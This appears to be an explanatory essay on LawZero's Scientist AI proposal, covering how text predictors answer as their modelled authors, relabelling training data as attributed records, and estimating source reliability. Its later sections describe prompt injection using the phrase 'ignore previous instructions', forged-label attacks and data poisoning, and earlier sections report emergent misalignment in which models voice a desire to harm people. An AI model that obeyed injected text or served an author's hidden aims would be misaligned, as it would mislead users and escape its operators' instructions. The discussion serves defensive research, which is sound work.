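# Separating what an author asserts from what is true, as a safeguard against a predictor speaking as the people it models

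## How a text predictor comes to answer as its authors would

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, most of which people wrote, until it predicts well how a given document continues. People make mistakes and write for reasons of their own, so a program that predicts their writing well has to reproduce their mistakes and motives along with their knowledge. This causes trouble when somebody asks the program whether a claim is true, because it may answer as a certain kind of author would.

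One proposed remedy changes the form of the training data. Where a document contains the sentence X, the developers store a record that a particular source wrote X. The program treats the truth of X as a separate unknown and infers it from all the records together. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and colleagues at the non-profit LawZero have been the main developers of this idea, under the name Scientist AI.

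### Predicting a document and guessing its author

Building a language model usually starts with training it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The training score depends only on how well the model predicts the document, so if the document is a pamphlet on the healing powers of spring water, the model scores well by giving the pamphlet's claims a high probability, whether or not they are true.

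Knowledge of the world still helps a great deal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, give the example of a document that begins to work out 347 × 28: the best way to predict the rest is to multiply. But to continue a speech by Barack Obama, a model needs a model of Obama, and to continue an argument on a web forum it needs some grip on what each participant thinks and wants. In symbols, the right prediction is an average over possible authors:

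p(next | text so far) = Σₐ p(author a | text so far) × p(next | author a, text so far)

A network need not compute this sum explicitly, but whatever it computes has to produce about the same numbers. The first factor in the sum is a guess about who is writing.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes the classic demonstration, a toy experiment with an imagined encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of them (A-type) believe the statements on list A, a third (B-type) believe those on list B, and a third (O-type) believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes statements they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and used them to train a small LSTM, an older kind of neural network than the one behind today's chatbots. The training data did not label who wrote each article.

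When Andreas had the trained network produce articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the even split in the data. The small surplus of O-type articles may be slips, since one stray B statement turns an A article into an O article. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time on articles held back from training. Andreas also steered the network by starting it from the average internal state for A-type articles, which made it produce A-type statements 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

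The author's type is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that has to be inferred from what it helps to explain. Before reading anything, a sensible reader of the encyclopedia gives each type a prior probability of one third, then updates these to posterior probabilities after reading part of an article. Suppose the two lists are equally long and share nothing. One statement from list A rules out a B-type author and makes an A-type author twice as likely as an O-type, because the O-type would have drawn from list B half the time. Each further A statement doubles the odds, so after five in a row they are 32 to 1. The only articles that would still fool this reader are those whose O-type author drew all five statements from one list, about 2% of the total. So if each token stands for one statement, the 98% that Andreas measured is about as good as inference can get.

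Nothing in the network corresponds to an opinion about which list is right. Andreas generalises this to any corpus whose authors hold incompatible beliefs. There is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about a given proposition, because it encodes beliefs only for the individual authors it models in context. The toy example is starker than real life, because no world exists outside the encyclopedia to make list A true and list B false. Real authors mostly write about the same world, and the Scientist AI proposal tries to make use of that.

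### How much current models infer about authors

Current models can infer much more than an author's type. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Memorisation is least likely to explain the results of their test on 15,136 peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. There were 3,342 reviewers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right one for 55% of the reviews.

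Part of this is associating people with their research topics. In a smaller test on 34 new papers, Claude Opus 5.5 could name a co-author for 12% of them when given five topic keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The rest depends heavily on exposure. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 76% of the reviews by people whose names it rated most familiar, and on none by people it rated wholly unfamiliar.

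Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and subforum, and then asked it who had written them. It named the intended user for 74 of the 166 users whom it both rated as familiar and had identified from their real comments, and for none of the 149 who met neither condition. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so a human reader might find them less convincing. Still, the model seems to use the same knowledge to recognise a writer and to imitate one, as the sum over authors would suggest.

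These were finished assistants answering an explicit request, so the study doesn't show that a model works out the author whenever it predicts a word. Failing such a request wouldn't show that a model doesn't do this, because a model can carry an inference about the author and still get it wrong when asked. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, searched the internal states of six openly available models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, for information on whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on those states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

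### Why "is X true?" gets an author's reply

To a model that has only been trained to predict the next token, a question such as "Is it true that X?" is the opening of a document. The model's answer is a likely continuation of that document, meaning what someone answering the question in that setting would write. If the setting suggests a careful expert, the model will draw on what it has learned about experts in the field, and if the setting suggests a crank, it will answer as a crank would.

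TruthfulQA, an old benchmark, consists of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. According to Andreas's account of the results, a language model of the time answered roughly 38% of the questions truthfully under a neutral prompt. When the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had deliberated carefully, the figure rose to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the change came from the kind of author they implied. Under the neutral prompt, larger models did worse than smaller ones, which makes sense if they were better at predicting what people commonly say. These percentages should not be read as describing current assistants, but they illustrate how a predictor's answers can depend on the author it models.

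Even when asked to answer as Professor Smith, the model got 42% of the questions wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why an instruction such as "only make true statements" can't eliminate such errors. In the texts the model learned from, people who have received that instruction still say false things, because they are lying or mistaken. A faithful predictor has to allow for this, so the instruction only leads it to answer as an author who has promised to be truthful.

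A predictor's training text is also limited by what its authors could have known, and models trained only on old text show the effect. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on English text from 1700 to 1913 and measured how well it predicted short descriptions of historical events up to 2025. Descriptions of events after 1913 became harder for it to predict, while an ordinary modern model showed little change across the years. Models trained on old text also pick up the values in it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, warn that their model, trained on text from before 1931, reflects the culture of that text and can offend its users.

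The "author" here is a construct. To say that a predictor answers as its authors would is shorthand for saying that it answers as their texts would probably continue. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had volunteers converse with talkie, and they caution that such a conversation does not establish what people in 1930 believed. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, questions more broadly whether modelling texts yields a model of the minds behind them, and notes that the written record is a biased sample.

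Commercial assistants go through a further stage, post-training, in which developers reinforce helpful and accurate replies. On the view that Marks and colleagues defend, this stage mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned to simulate while predicting text. A model asked whether X is true then answers as the Assistant would. The answer will often be right, since developers work hard to make the character knowledgeable, but it can still show traces of the human writers the model learned from. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the character's values come from whatever those fragments happen to contain. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, it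 is unsettled how far this view explains the behaviour of assistants.

### Quoting an author, reporting the belief, serving the aim

Suppose the spring-water pamphlet's author sincerely believes the water cures gout and also owns the spring. If someone asks what this author would say about gout and the model replies that the author would recommend the water, it is correctly reporting the author's view, which any useful predictor must be able to do. If someone asks whether the water cures gout and the model says yes, it is giving the author's belief as the answer. If someone asks what to do about a painful toe and the model steers them towards visiting the spring, it is serving the author's aim. It could do this without saying anything false, by mentioning satisfied visitors and not mentioning doctors.

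Only reporting an author's belief and serving an author's aim are faults, and "answering in an author's voice" will refer to those two. Serving an aim is harder to catch. Anyone who checks the claim about gout will find the error, but an answer can serve an aim by including only selected facts, all of which can pass a check.

Experiments suggest that quoting a belief and reporting one also differ inside the network. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) induced models to play historical figures, such as Darwin, and tested them on false statements that the figure would have accepted, for instance that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They used a truth probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal state and scores a statement between 0 (typical of false statements) and 1 (typical of true ones). Instructions alone made Llama 3.3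 70B answer every question about its identity in character, with little change in how it represented truth. Further training on 300 in-character answers per figure moved the score of the old falsehoods by only 0.05, and when a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the model defended them 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which trains the character's outlook into the model, moved the score by 0.12 and raised the share of defended claims to 62%.

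A model can speak as Darwin while its internal scoring of the facts stays roughly the same, though enough training of the wrong kind can begin to shift that scoring too. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that the probes used to measure this scoring may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. This is a significant concern for a proposal meant to separate what is true from what people say.

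Evidence about aims is more indirect. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a mechanism in which the context evokes a particular sort of person, the model infers that such a person would have a certain goal, and it generates words that enact the goal, even though the goal isn't mentioned in the prompt. Emergent misalignment fits this account well. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests went on to express a desire to harm people. As Marks and colleagues explain it, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably malicious, so training on that behaviour shifts the model towards a malicious character. The best support comes from a variant of the experiment in which the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The same code, which now implies a different sort of author, no longer produces the broad change.

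Direct instruction about the Assistant isn't needed either. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained further on third-person stories about human characters took on some of those characters' traits when they answered as the Assistant. Having such traits is not the same as pursuing aims across many conversations, which neither experiment demonstrates. Both do show that what a model learns about the people in its texts can change how it behaves when it is supposed to speak for itself.

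### Explaining text instead of continuing it

The Scientist AI proposal is based on the idea that a system could study people without imitating them. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The latest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a predictor that takes a question and a context and returns a probability. Its training data record most text as communication acts, meaning only that a given source said a given thing. Whether that thing is true becomes a latent variable, much like the author's type in the encyclopedia. A component called the Explainer proposes further unobserved statements that might account for the records. The training target is the posterior, the probabilities that follow from updating a prior on the whole dataset. An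 author's aim then helps explain the text, but the predictor has no incentive to pursue it, since training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad. The system is also unfinished, as the 2026 paper gives requirements for relabelling the text but leaves the algorithm open.

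Two questions follow. The first is whether the separation works, meaning that the variable called "true" tracks truth and that the predictor, when asked about the world, no longer presents an author's beliefs as fact or serves an author's aims. The second is how much data, training and computation at the time of answering the separation needs, compared with predicting the next token alone.

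## Recording that a claim was made without recording it as true

The Scientist AI predictor works with statements, each of which must be either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, even though nobody yet knows whether it is true. The training data consist of statements that the developers take to be true, and the predictor must treat them all as true.

If a Bayesian reasoner accepts a false statement X from such a dataset as an observation, no later evidence can correct the error, because P(X | X and anything else) = 1. Accepting both X and its negation is worse, because the pair has a prior probability of zero and the formula for updating divides by zero. The web contains many such contradictions, for instance about whether the Sun revolves around the Earth. But a reasoner can accept both that Ptolemy wrote that it does and that Copernicus wrote that it doesn't,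 since both of those statements are true and they don't contradict each other. Contextualization rewrites raw text in this attributed form.

### Two kinds of record

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a dataset contextualized when its syntax marks every record as exactly one of two kinds. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of an executed computation, or a proved statement. A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, along with the source, venue and time. It may also identify the utterance as a claim about the world. Records are communication acts by default, so most of the web and most of the scientific literature are recorded that way.

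The predictor also needs factual syntax, the form of statement reserved for claims about the world itself, to consider hypotheses that nobody has verified. Writing "the spring water cures gout" as a hypothesis in this syntax makes clear that the question is about the water rather than what the pamphlet's author would say, without endorsing the claim.

In one example from Bengio and colleagues, "Hello!" can't be a statement because it is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" can be. From many such records, the predictor can learn when people greet each other without gaining an incentive to greet anyone itself.

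"Red is the best color" is phrased as a claim about the world, but Bengio and colleagues take it to express a preference. They rewrite it in two ways. "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'" fits the definition, but "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" does not, because it describes a state of mind, and the paper lists people's thoughts and beliefs among the things that nobody can observe. Bengio might have said that red is the best color as a joke or to be polite.

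Their longest example is a claim from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The developers would store the fact that this claim appeared in the FAQ in 2025. They would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis, which should end up with a negligible probability because it conflicts with the bulk of the data. One measurement can't settle the matter, since an accelerometer lying on a table reads 9.8 m/s² upward, as it would if the claim were true.

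The paper's example of a verified fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is harder to reconcile with the definition, because it is a theory that explains many measurements, not a direct measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. Bengio and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that scientific theories enter the data as communication acts, so the predictor need not treat the current consensus as true. A labeller who applied the definition strictly would mark the telescope readings as verified facts and leave the predictor to infer the orbit. But Bengio and colleagues also let the designers assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements, so in practice the designers' confidence in a statement can also qualify it as a verified fact.

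### From "truthification" to "contextualization"

In February 2025, before the definition was written, Bengio and colleagues distinguished whether a statement is true from whether people say it. They wanted a system that computes the probability of an event separately from the probability that somebody would describe it in certain words. The two probabilities can be very different. For example, hardly anybody writes that bricks are heavier than feathers, even though it is true.

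The slides of an October talk by Bengio (2025), *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, use the term "truthified data" for data in which verified facts are written as "X is true" and opinions as "someone wrote X". In a talk published in November, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a "truthification pipeline" that would convert all the text used to train current models into true statements. The source of a text would determine its form. Proven theorems would count as facts, while tweets and even the claims in scientific papers would count as communication acts.

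The newer name emphasizes what attribution preserves. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an engineering team that calculates a satellite's trajectory with Newtonian mechanics. People may dispute whether Newton's laws are accurate enough for that satellite, but the team's report shows that the team used them. If the satellite strays from the calculated path, the report also reveals something about the team's reasoning.

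The 2026 paper gave this a formal definition that lists what counts as a fact. It describes what the records must look like but doesn't supply a program to produce them from a web page.

In an interview with Bengio for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested having language models label who said what, when and where. They could also list largely trusted facts, with some human oversight, starting with things that 99.9% of people would agree on. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan, but that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to such a rough early version. Near-universal agreement is a different test from measurement, computation or proof. The scheme is also meant to address the tendency of ordinary language models to answer as the people they model would, yet the plan gives those models the labelling.

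### Uttering, asserting and vouching

Philosophers of language distinguish uttering a sentence from asserting it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that somebody can say "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The speaker understands the sentence but hasn't asserted it. To assert something is to present it as true, and people usually expect an asserter to defend the claim against reasonable challenges and to retract it if it proves unsupported. An asserter need not believe the claim, since an insincere assertion is still an assertion. Vouching goes a step further, and here it means that whoever compiles the dataset puts their own credibility behind the content.

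Every communication act records that something was said. If it also identifies the statement as a claim, it records that someone asserted it. The developers vouch for the content only when they store it as a factual observation.

Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider whether X is true whenever a communication act asserts X. Someone therefore has to decide whether the speaker was asserting anything, which is often unclear from the words alone.

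### Difficult texts and who has to judge them

*Robinson Crusoe* was published in 1719 with a title page that credited the book to Crusoe and left out Daniel Defoe. A careful record would be that Defoe wrote, in a novel published in London that year, that Crusoe lived on an island for 28 years. To write this, a labeller has to know already that the book is fiction, because the preface presents it as a history of fact. Marking the sentence as a claim by mistake would do little harm, because the Explainer would estimate whether a man called Crusoe really lived on the island, and other evidence could make that very unlikely. Naming Crusoe as the source would be worse, because the record would be false and the predictor would have to treat it as true that a fictional man wrote a book.

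The safest way to record an ironic statement is to quote it exactly. Suppose a passenger whose train is two hours late posts "Fantastic service as always". If the record quotes the post and gives its time and place, the predictor can learn that people write such things when trains are late. If the labeller instead writes that the passenger praised the railway, the record presents a misreading as fact. Even the correct paraphrase, that the passenger complained, records an interpretation as an observation, as does "Yoshua prefers the color red".

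When one source reports what another said, the developers have to decide which part to record as fact. If a newspaper prints that a minister said a dam is safe, the developers have seen only the newspaper. They should therefore record that the newspaper printed this on a certain day, and treat both the minister's statement and the dam's safety as hypotheses.

Being this strict everywhere would be hard. Fornasiere and colleagues treat it as true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. But the surviving manuscripts of his astronomy date from centuries after his death, and a developer probably has a modern edition that attributes the words to him. Someone has to decide that the copyists, editors and translators in between were reliable enough to leave out of the record.

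Suppose the company bottling the spring water publishes a log of arsenic readings from its own sensor. The log is a communication act, because the developers only saw numbers that a company with something to sell had listed on a web page. If they had measured the arsenic directly, the values would be factual observations. To store "the arsenic level was 4 micrograms per litre" as a fact, they would have to vouch for the company's honesty and the sensor's calibration. Even accurate readings can mislead if the company publishes only the months with low arsenic levels.

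Bengio and colleagues rely on observations from medical studies and replicated experiments to give the predictor some direct training in factual syntax. Nearly all scientific data are second-hand, so treating every second-hand reading as a communication act would rule out most of that training. Somebody therefore has to decide which publishers of measurements to believe.

A retracted study does not have to be deleted if it was recorded as a communication act. For example, if researchers reported in 2019 that a drug lowers blood pressure and the journal withdrew the article in 2022, both records remain true, and the editors' judgement becomes further evidence about the drug. But if the labeller stored the trial's measurements as factual observations and the researchers turn out to have invented them, the developers have to find the false records, remove them and retrain the predictor.

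Even proofs, which seem the safest category, can contain mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found an error in it in 1890. A labeller working in 1885 would reasonably have stored the theorem as proven. The theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed in 1976 with the help of a computer, but a labeller who had also stored every step of Kempe's argument as true would have recorded at least one falsehood. Today a proof-checking program can do most of the checking, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement it checked means the same as the English sentence in the dataset.

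Text written by an AI raises the question of who the "named agent" is. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", meaning borderline cases. They reject the view that a chatbot is a proxy, like a child who speaks for her father when he sends her to buy flour, partly because there is usually a clear person behind a human proxy and often none behind a chatbot. A labeller can avoid the question by recording which model produced the text and what it was responding to, but that information is often missing. When people post a chatbot's answer under their own names, a labeller can truthfully record that they posted it but not that they wrote it. Language models may not be much help in spotting these cases, since those in Laubrock's study did poorly when asked whether a person or an AI had written a text.

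The definition is easy to misapply to a language model's answer, because a language model is a program and its answer is literally the output of an executed computation. The observed fact is only that this model produced this text. When a calculator returns 9,716 for 347 × 28, developers can also vouch that the answer is right because they know the program multiplies correctly, but they have no such assurance about what a chatbot says about gout.

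### Claims that may have no truth value

Some philosophers think "torture is wrong" is true or false in the same way as "the Earth is flat". Others, called non-cognitivists, think it expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that their scheme has to take a side. They reply that the records don't depend on this dispute, because everyone can agree that a given person either did or didn't say "torture is wrong". They add that even if moral claims have truth values, the predictor isn't guaranteed to converge on the moral truth, just as human scientists aren't. Their argument for the predictor's accuracy covers only claims with a determinate truth value.

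The reply works for the records, but the labeller still faces the dispute when deciding whether the speaker made a claim about the world. If the labeller decides that the speaker did, the Explainer must consider whether torture is wrong, as though there were a fact of the matter. If the labeller instead treats the sentence like the remark about red, the scheme presupposes non-cognitivism.

Many ordinary claims are hard to label as true or false. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that a statement may be vague, ambiguous or subjective, or that there may be no consensus about the facts. "The economy is doing well" could have all of these problems at once.

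This matters because LawZero's first intended use for the predictor is to estimate whether an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. "Harm" is also a contested word. Bengio and colleagues leave people to specify the harmful event. They acknowledge that choosing it well is a very difficult normative question, and they don't try to resolve it.

### Hostile text and labelling mistakes

Some people will write text to manipulate the predictor. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" in a web page or email that an AI system will read. This can work because an ordinary language model receives its operator's instructions and the web page as one stream of text. Bengio describes this problem as a confusion of code and data. In the Scientist AI design, any document the system fetches while answering a query must go through contextualization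 first. The attack then becomes a record that a certain page contained the words "ignore previous instructions", which may be evidence about the page's author but isn't an instruction to follow.

This works only if outsiders cannot forge the labels. In a similar attack on databases, a website visitor types a quotation mark into a form to end the text early, then adds a command. An attacker could likewise write a page that imitates the end of a quotation followed by a factual record, and the software would have to neutralise such imitations. The attribution must be secure too. When an audience member asked about poisoned data, Bengio said in part that the pipeline must ensure that text attributed to a web page really comes from that page.

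Poisoning means planting text in the training data to change what a model learns. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Without a later fix, an ordinary model trained on it would output the claim as fact, and every extra copy would make the problem worse. A contextualized dataset records each copy as another instance of someone saying that the Earth is flat. Fornasiere and colleagues write that this need not change what the model treats as true, but they don't rule it out. Thousands of apparently independent witnesses are some evidence for a claim, so a poisoner would do best to fake independent sources or attack the labelling software. Bengio and colleagues concede that contextualization doesn't rule out attacks on the labeller or on the training data as a whole, and their formal analysis assumes that nobody has selected the data to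 cause harm.

Labelling mistakes are a problem even without an attacker. If a labeller files a real measurement as a communication act, some information is lost, but the predictor can still infer that the measurement was probably right. Filing a falsehood as a fact gives it a probability of 1. With a million factual records and an error rate of one in a thousand, the predictor would be trained to be certain of a thousand falsehoods and to make its other probabilities consistent with them. This is a good reason to label records as communication acts by default.

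Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare. They recommend checks to flag suspicious records and, where safety is at stake, greater uncertainty or refusal to answer. The checks should help, but a reasoner that has accepted a false record treats it as certain, so the extra uncertainty must come from another source.

One way to restore the doubt would be to treat the label itself as evidence. Suppose a labeller marks 95% of true candidates as verified, but also 1% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the label would raise the probability that a statement is true from 50% to 99%, or from 1% to only 49%. Under the current definition, it would raise either probability to 100%. The drawback is that "verified" would then mean only that the labeller had called the statement verified. That is a communication act with the labeller as its source, so the dataset would no longer contain any claims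 about the world that the predictor has to accept as certain.

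## Inferring the author and the truth of the claim together

When a manufacturer writes that its compound is safe, a contextualized dataset records only that the company wrote this. How strong this evidence is about the compound depends on the company. If the company would call the compound safe whatever its tests showed, the statement is almost no evidence of safety. If the compound turns out to be toxic, the statement becomes evidence that the company was mistaken or lying. The Scientist AI predictor therefore has to estimate the compound's safety and the company's reliability together, by working out which facts and which kind of author would best explain the text.

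### The world, the author and the text

The facts influence what an author believes, and the author's beliefs and aims influence what they write. Let t be the truth variable for a claim X, equal to 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. Let a stand for the author variables: what the author believes about X, how reliable the author is, and what the author wants. If c is the record that this author asserted X, then its probability is

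P(c) = Σₜ Σₐ P(t) × P(a | t) × P(c | t, a)

P(t) is how plausible X was beforehand. P(a | t) depends on t because competent authors tend to believe what is true. P(c | t, a) is the chance that such an author would write X. For an ordinary text predictor, the corresponding sum runs only over authors. A good predictor may well use information about t, but nothing in its training singles out t as something a user can ask about.

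Bayes' rule then gives both posteriors. The probability that X is true is the part of the sum with t = 1, divided by the whole sum. The probability that the author is dishonest is the part with dishonest authors, divided by the same sum.

Suppose the prior probability that a compound is toxic is 0.2. A laboratory reports that it is toxic, which the laboratory would do with probability 0.9 if the compound is toxic and 0.1 if it isn't. The manufacturer says it is safe, which the company would do with probability 0.95 if the compound is toxic and 0.99 if it isn't. Assuming that the two sources err independently, the two possibilities get these weights:

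toxic: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.171

not toxic: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.079

The posterior probability of toxicity is 0.171 / (0.171 + 0.079), or about 0.68. The laboratory's report alone would have raised it to 0.69. The company's denial lowers it by only one percentage point because the company would almost certainly have issued a denial whether or not the compound was toxic. An admission is five times as likely if the compound is toxic, so it would have raised the probability from 0.69 to 0.92.

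Now suppose somebody asks whether the manufacturer's next statement will call the compound toxic. The probability is 0.68 × 0.05 + 0.32 × 0.01, or about 0.04. So the same model gives a probability of 0.68 that the compound is toxic and 0.04 that the manufacturer will say so, and both answers are correct. A system that answered 0.04 when asked whether the compound is toxic would be speaking as the manufacturer.

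The manufacturer's figures already sum over author variables. For example, they would follow if the company's tests led it to believe the compound was toxic in 50% of cases where it was and 10% of cases where it wasn't, and if the company admitted that belief one time in ten. With these extra assumptions, the model can also estimate what the company privately believes. After the laboratory's report and the company's denial, the probability that the company believes its compound is toxic is about 0.35. This is far from both the probability that the compound is toxic (0.68) and the probability that the company would say it is (0.04), so a system that could only choose between "true" and "what they say" would get the company's belief wrong.

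### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The example assumed somebody already knew how reliable each source was. Statisticians have long had ways to estimate reliability without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records that contain mistakes. Their model estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error when the patient's true response is unavailable.

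The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm starts with a guess about the observers' error rates and uses it to calculate how probable each possible true answer is for each patient. It then treats those probabilities as provisional answers and re-estimates the error rates from them. Observers who often disagree with the provisional answers get higher estimated error rates, so their answers get less weight in the next round. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

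Patterns of agreement contain information about accuracy, so this is less circular than it can sound. Suppose three doctors examine the same patients for a condition that half of the patients have. The doctors err independently, and each makes as many false positives as false negatives. Doctors A and B agree on 74% of patients, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for A, B and C would produce these figures. For example, A and B would both be right on 72% of patients and both wrong on 2%.

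However, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. In that case the doctors are usually wrong and the estimated diagnoses are all reversed. No amount of data on their agreement can rule this out, so the statistician has to assume that the doctors are usually right or look up the truth for a few patients. In the Scientist AI proposal, the factual observations can serve as those known answers. This leaves open whether they are enough to make the truth variable represent truth rather than something like informed opinion.

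Later researchers applied the idea to conflicting information on the web and called it truth discovery. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), these methods all give a source a high weight when it provides true information, and treat a claim as more credible when sources with high weights support it. The results can differ from a majority vote. In the survey's example, two of three sources list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, but a method that gives enough weight to the third can still select Hawaii.

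Most of these methods start by giving every source the same weight, so they depend on the majority being reasonably good. Li and colleagues mention a task where that condition failed, because 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of the 18 systems that served as sources. They report that even a small set of known truths can improve the results.

The results depend heavily on how the model defines a "reliable" source. Pasternack and Roth (2013), in *Latent Credibility Analysis*, treat the truth of each claim as a latent variable and explicitly model how sources choose what to say. In their simplest model, a source asserts the true claim with a probability called its honesty, and otherwise picks one of the false alternatives at random. This overrates sources that repeat what everybody knows. In a second model, a source that doesn't know the answer guesses, and its guesses can favor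 popular answers.

If 95% of sources make a true claim, a source that knows nothing and follows the crowd will make it with probability 0.95, while one that knows the truth 80% of the time and otherwise follows the crowd will make it with probability 0.99, so the claim barely distinguishes them. If only 5% of sources make the claim, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.81, and making it is strong evidence that a source knows the truth. In tests on city populations, book authors, stock predictions and predictions of US Supreme Court decisions, Pasternack and Roth found that their models could outperform the best earlier methods.

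A single reliability score may still be equally low for an ignorant source and for one that knows the truth and hides it. Most methods also assume that a source is equally reliable about everything, although a manufacturer may be careful about melting points and evasive about toxicity. Some of the systems that Li and colleagues survey score a source by topic or measure its bias separately. The author variables in the Scientist AI proposal go further, since they can include anything about an author that a sentence can describe.

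### Google's test on billions of claims

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, used this approach at Google to judge websites by the accuracy of their facts rather than by the sites' popularity. Sixteen extraction programs had collected 2.8 billion claims from more than two billion pages, each in a form such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". These programs made many mistakes, so the system had to account for the possibility that a page had never made the claim attributed to it.

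The model therefore has a latent variable for the true answer to each question and another for whether a page really gave a particular answer. A page with accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A and splits the remaining probability equally among the false ones. An extractor has one probability of finding a claim that is on the page and another of reporting a claim that isn't. An iterative procedure similar to EM estimates all of these together.

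In one of the paper's examples, four pages state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan, and two don't mention his nationality. The extractors produce 12 reports of each answer, so counting the reports gives a tie. But the three extractors that tend to agree mostly report "USA", and the model can attribute many of the "Kenya" reports to errors by two unreliable extractors.

The Scientist AI design has no such layer. If the labelling software misreads a page, the predictor has to accept the false record. Google's model shows that a system can treat its own records as uncertain, and that this matters when the extraction software makes more errors than the pages' authors do. An earlier study by the same group found that its extractors did make more errors than the authors.

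Dong and colleagues scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites for accuracy. They sampled 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and checked ten claims from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the claims were trivial or off-topic or because the extractors had misread them, and none failed for stating falsehoods. Only 20 of the 85 ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% on PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half on accuracy.

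The system's probabilities for claims were much more accurate when known facts helped set its starting values. When every site started at the same default accuracy of 0.8, the average squared error of those probabilities was 0.105. Using Freebase, a large public database of facts, to help set the starting values reduced the error to 0.054. These figures may overstate the improvement, since Freebase was also the main source of the answers used to score the system.

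Many sources also make too few claims for anyone to estimate their accuracy. About three quarters of the pages yielded fewer than five claims, so the researchers pooled small pages from the same website. Someone who posts about a compound only once presents the same problem. The source details in the Scientist AI records would let the predictor estimate an unfamiliar author's accuracy from that of similar authors.

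### When three more voices add nothing

Suppose three people post online that the compound is toxic. If each has tested it separately and is as accurate as the laboratory, each post multiplies the odds of toxicity by nine, and together they raise the probability from 0.68 to 0.999. If all three just repeated the laboratory's report, they would have posted the same thing whether or not the laboratory was right, so their posts add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.68.

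The predictor will often be unsure whether the posters copied or tested the compound themselves, so copying has to be another latent variable. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that all three were copying and a 50% chance that they had all tested the compound, the probability that it is toxic is 0.79. Unanimity can itself suggest copying, because twenty independent testers who are each right 90% of the time would usually include someone who got it wrong. With only a 10% prior chance of copying, three agreeing posts raise the probability of toxicity to 0.94, but twenty raise it to only 0.82.

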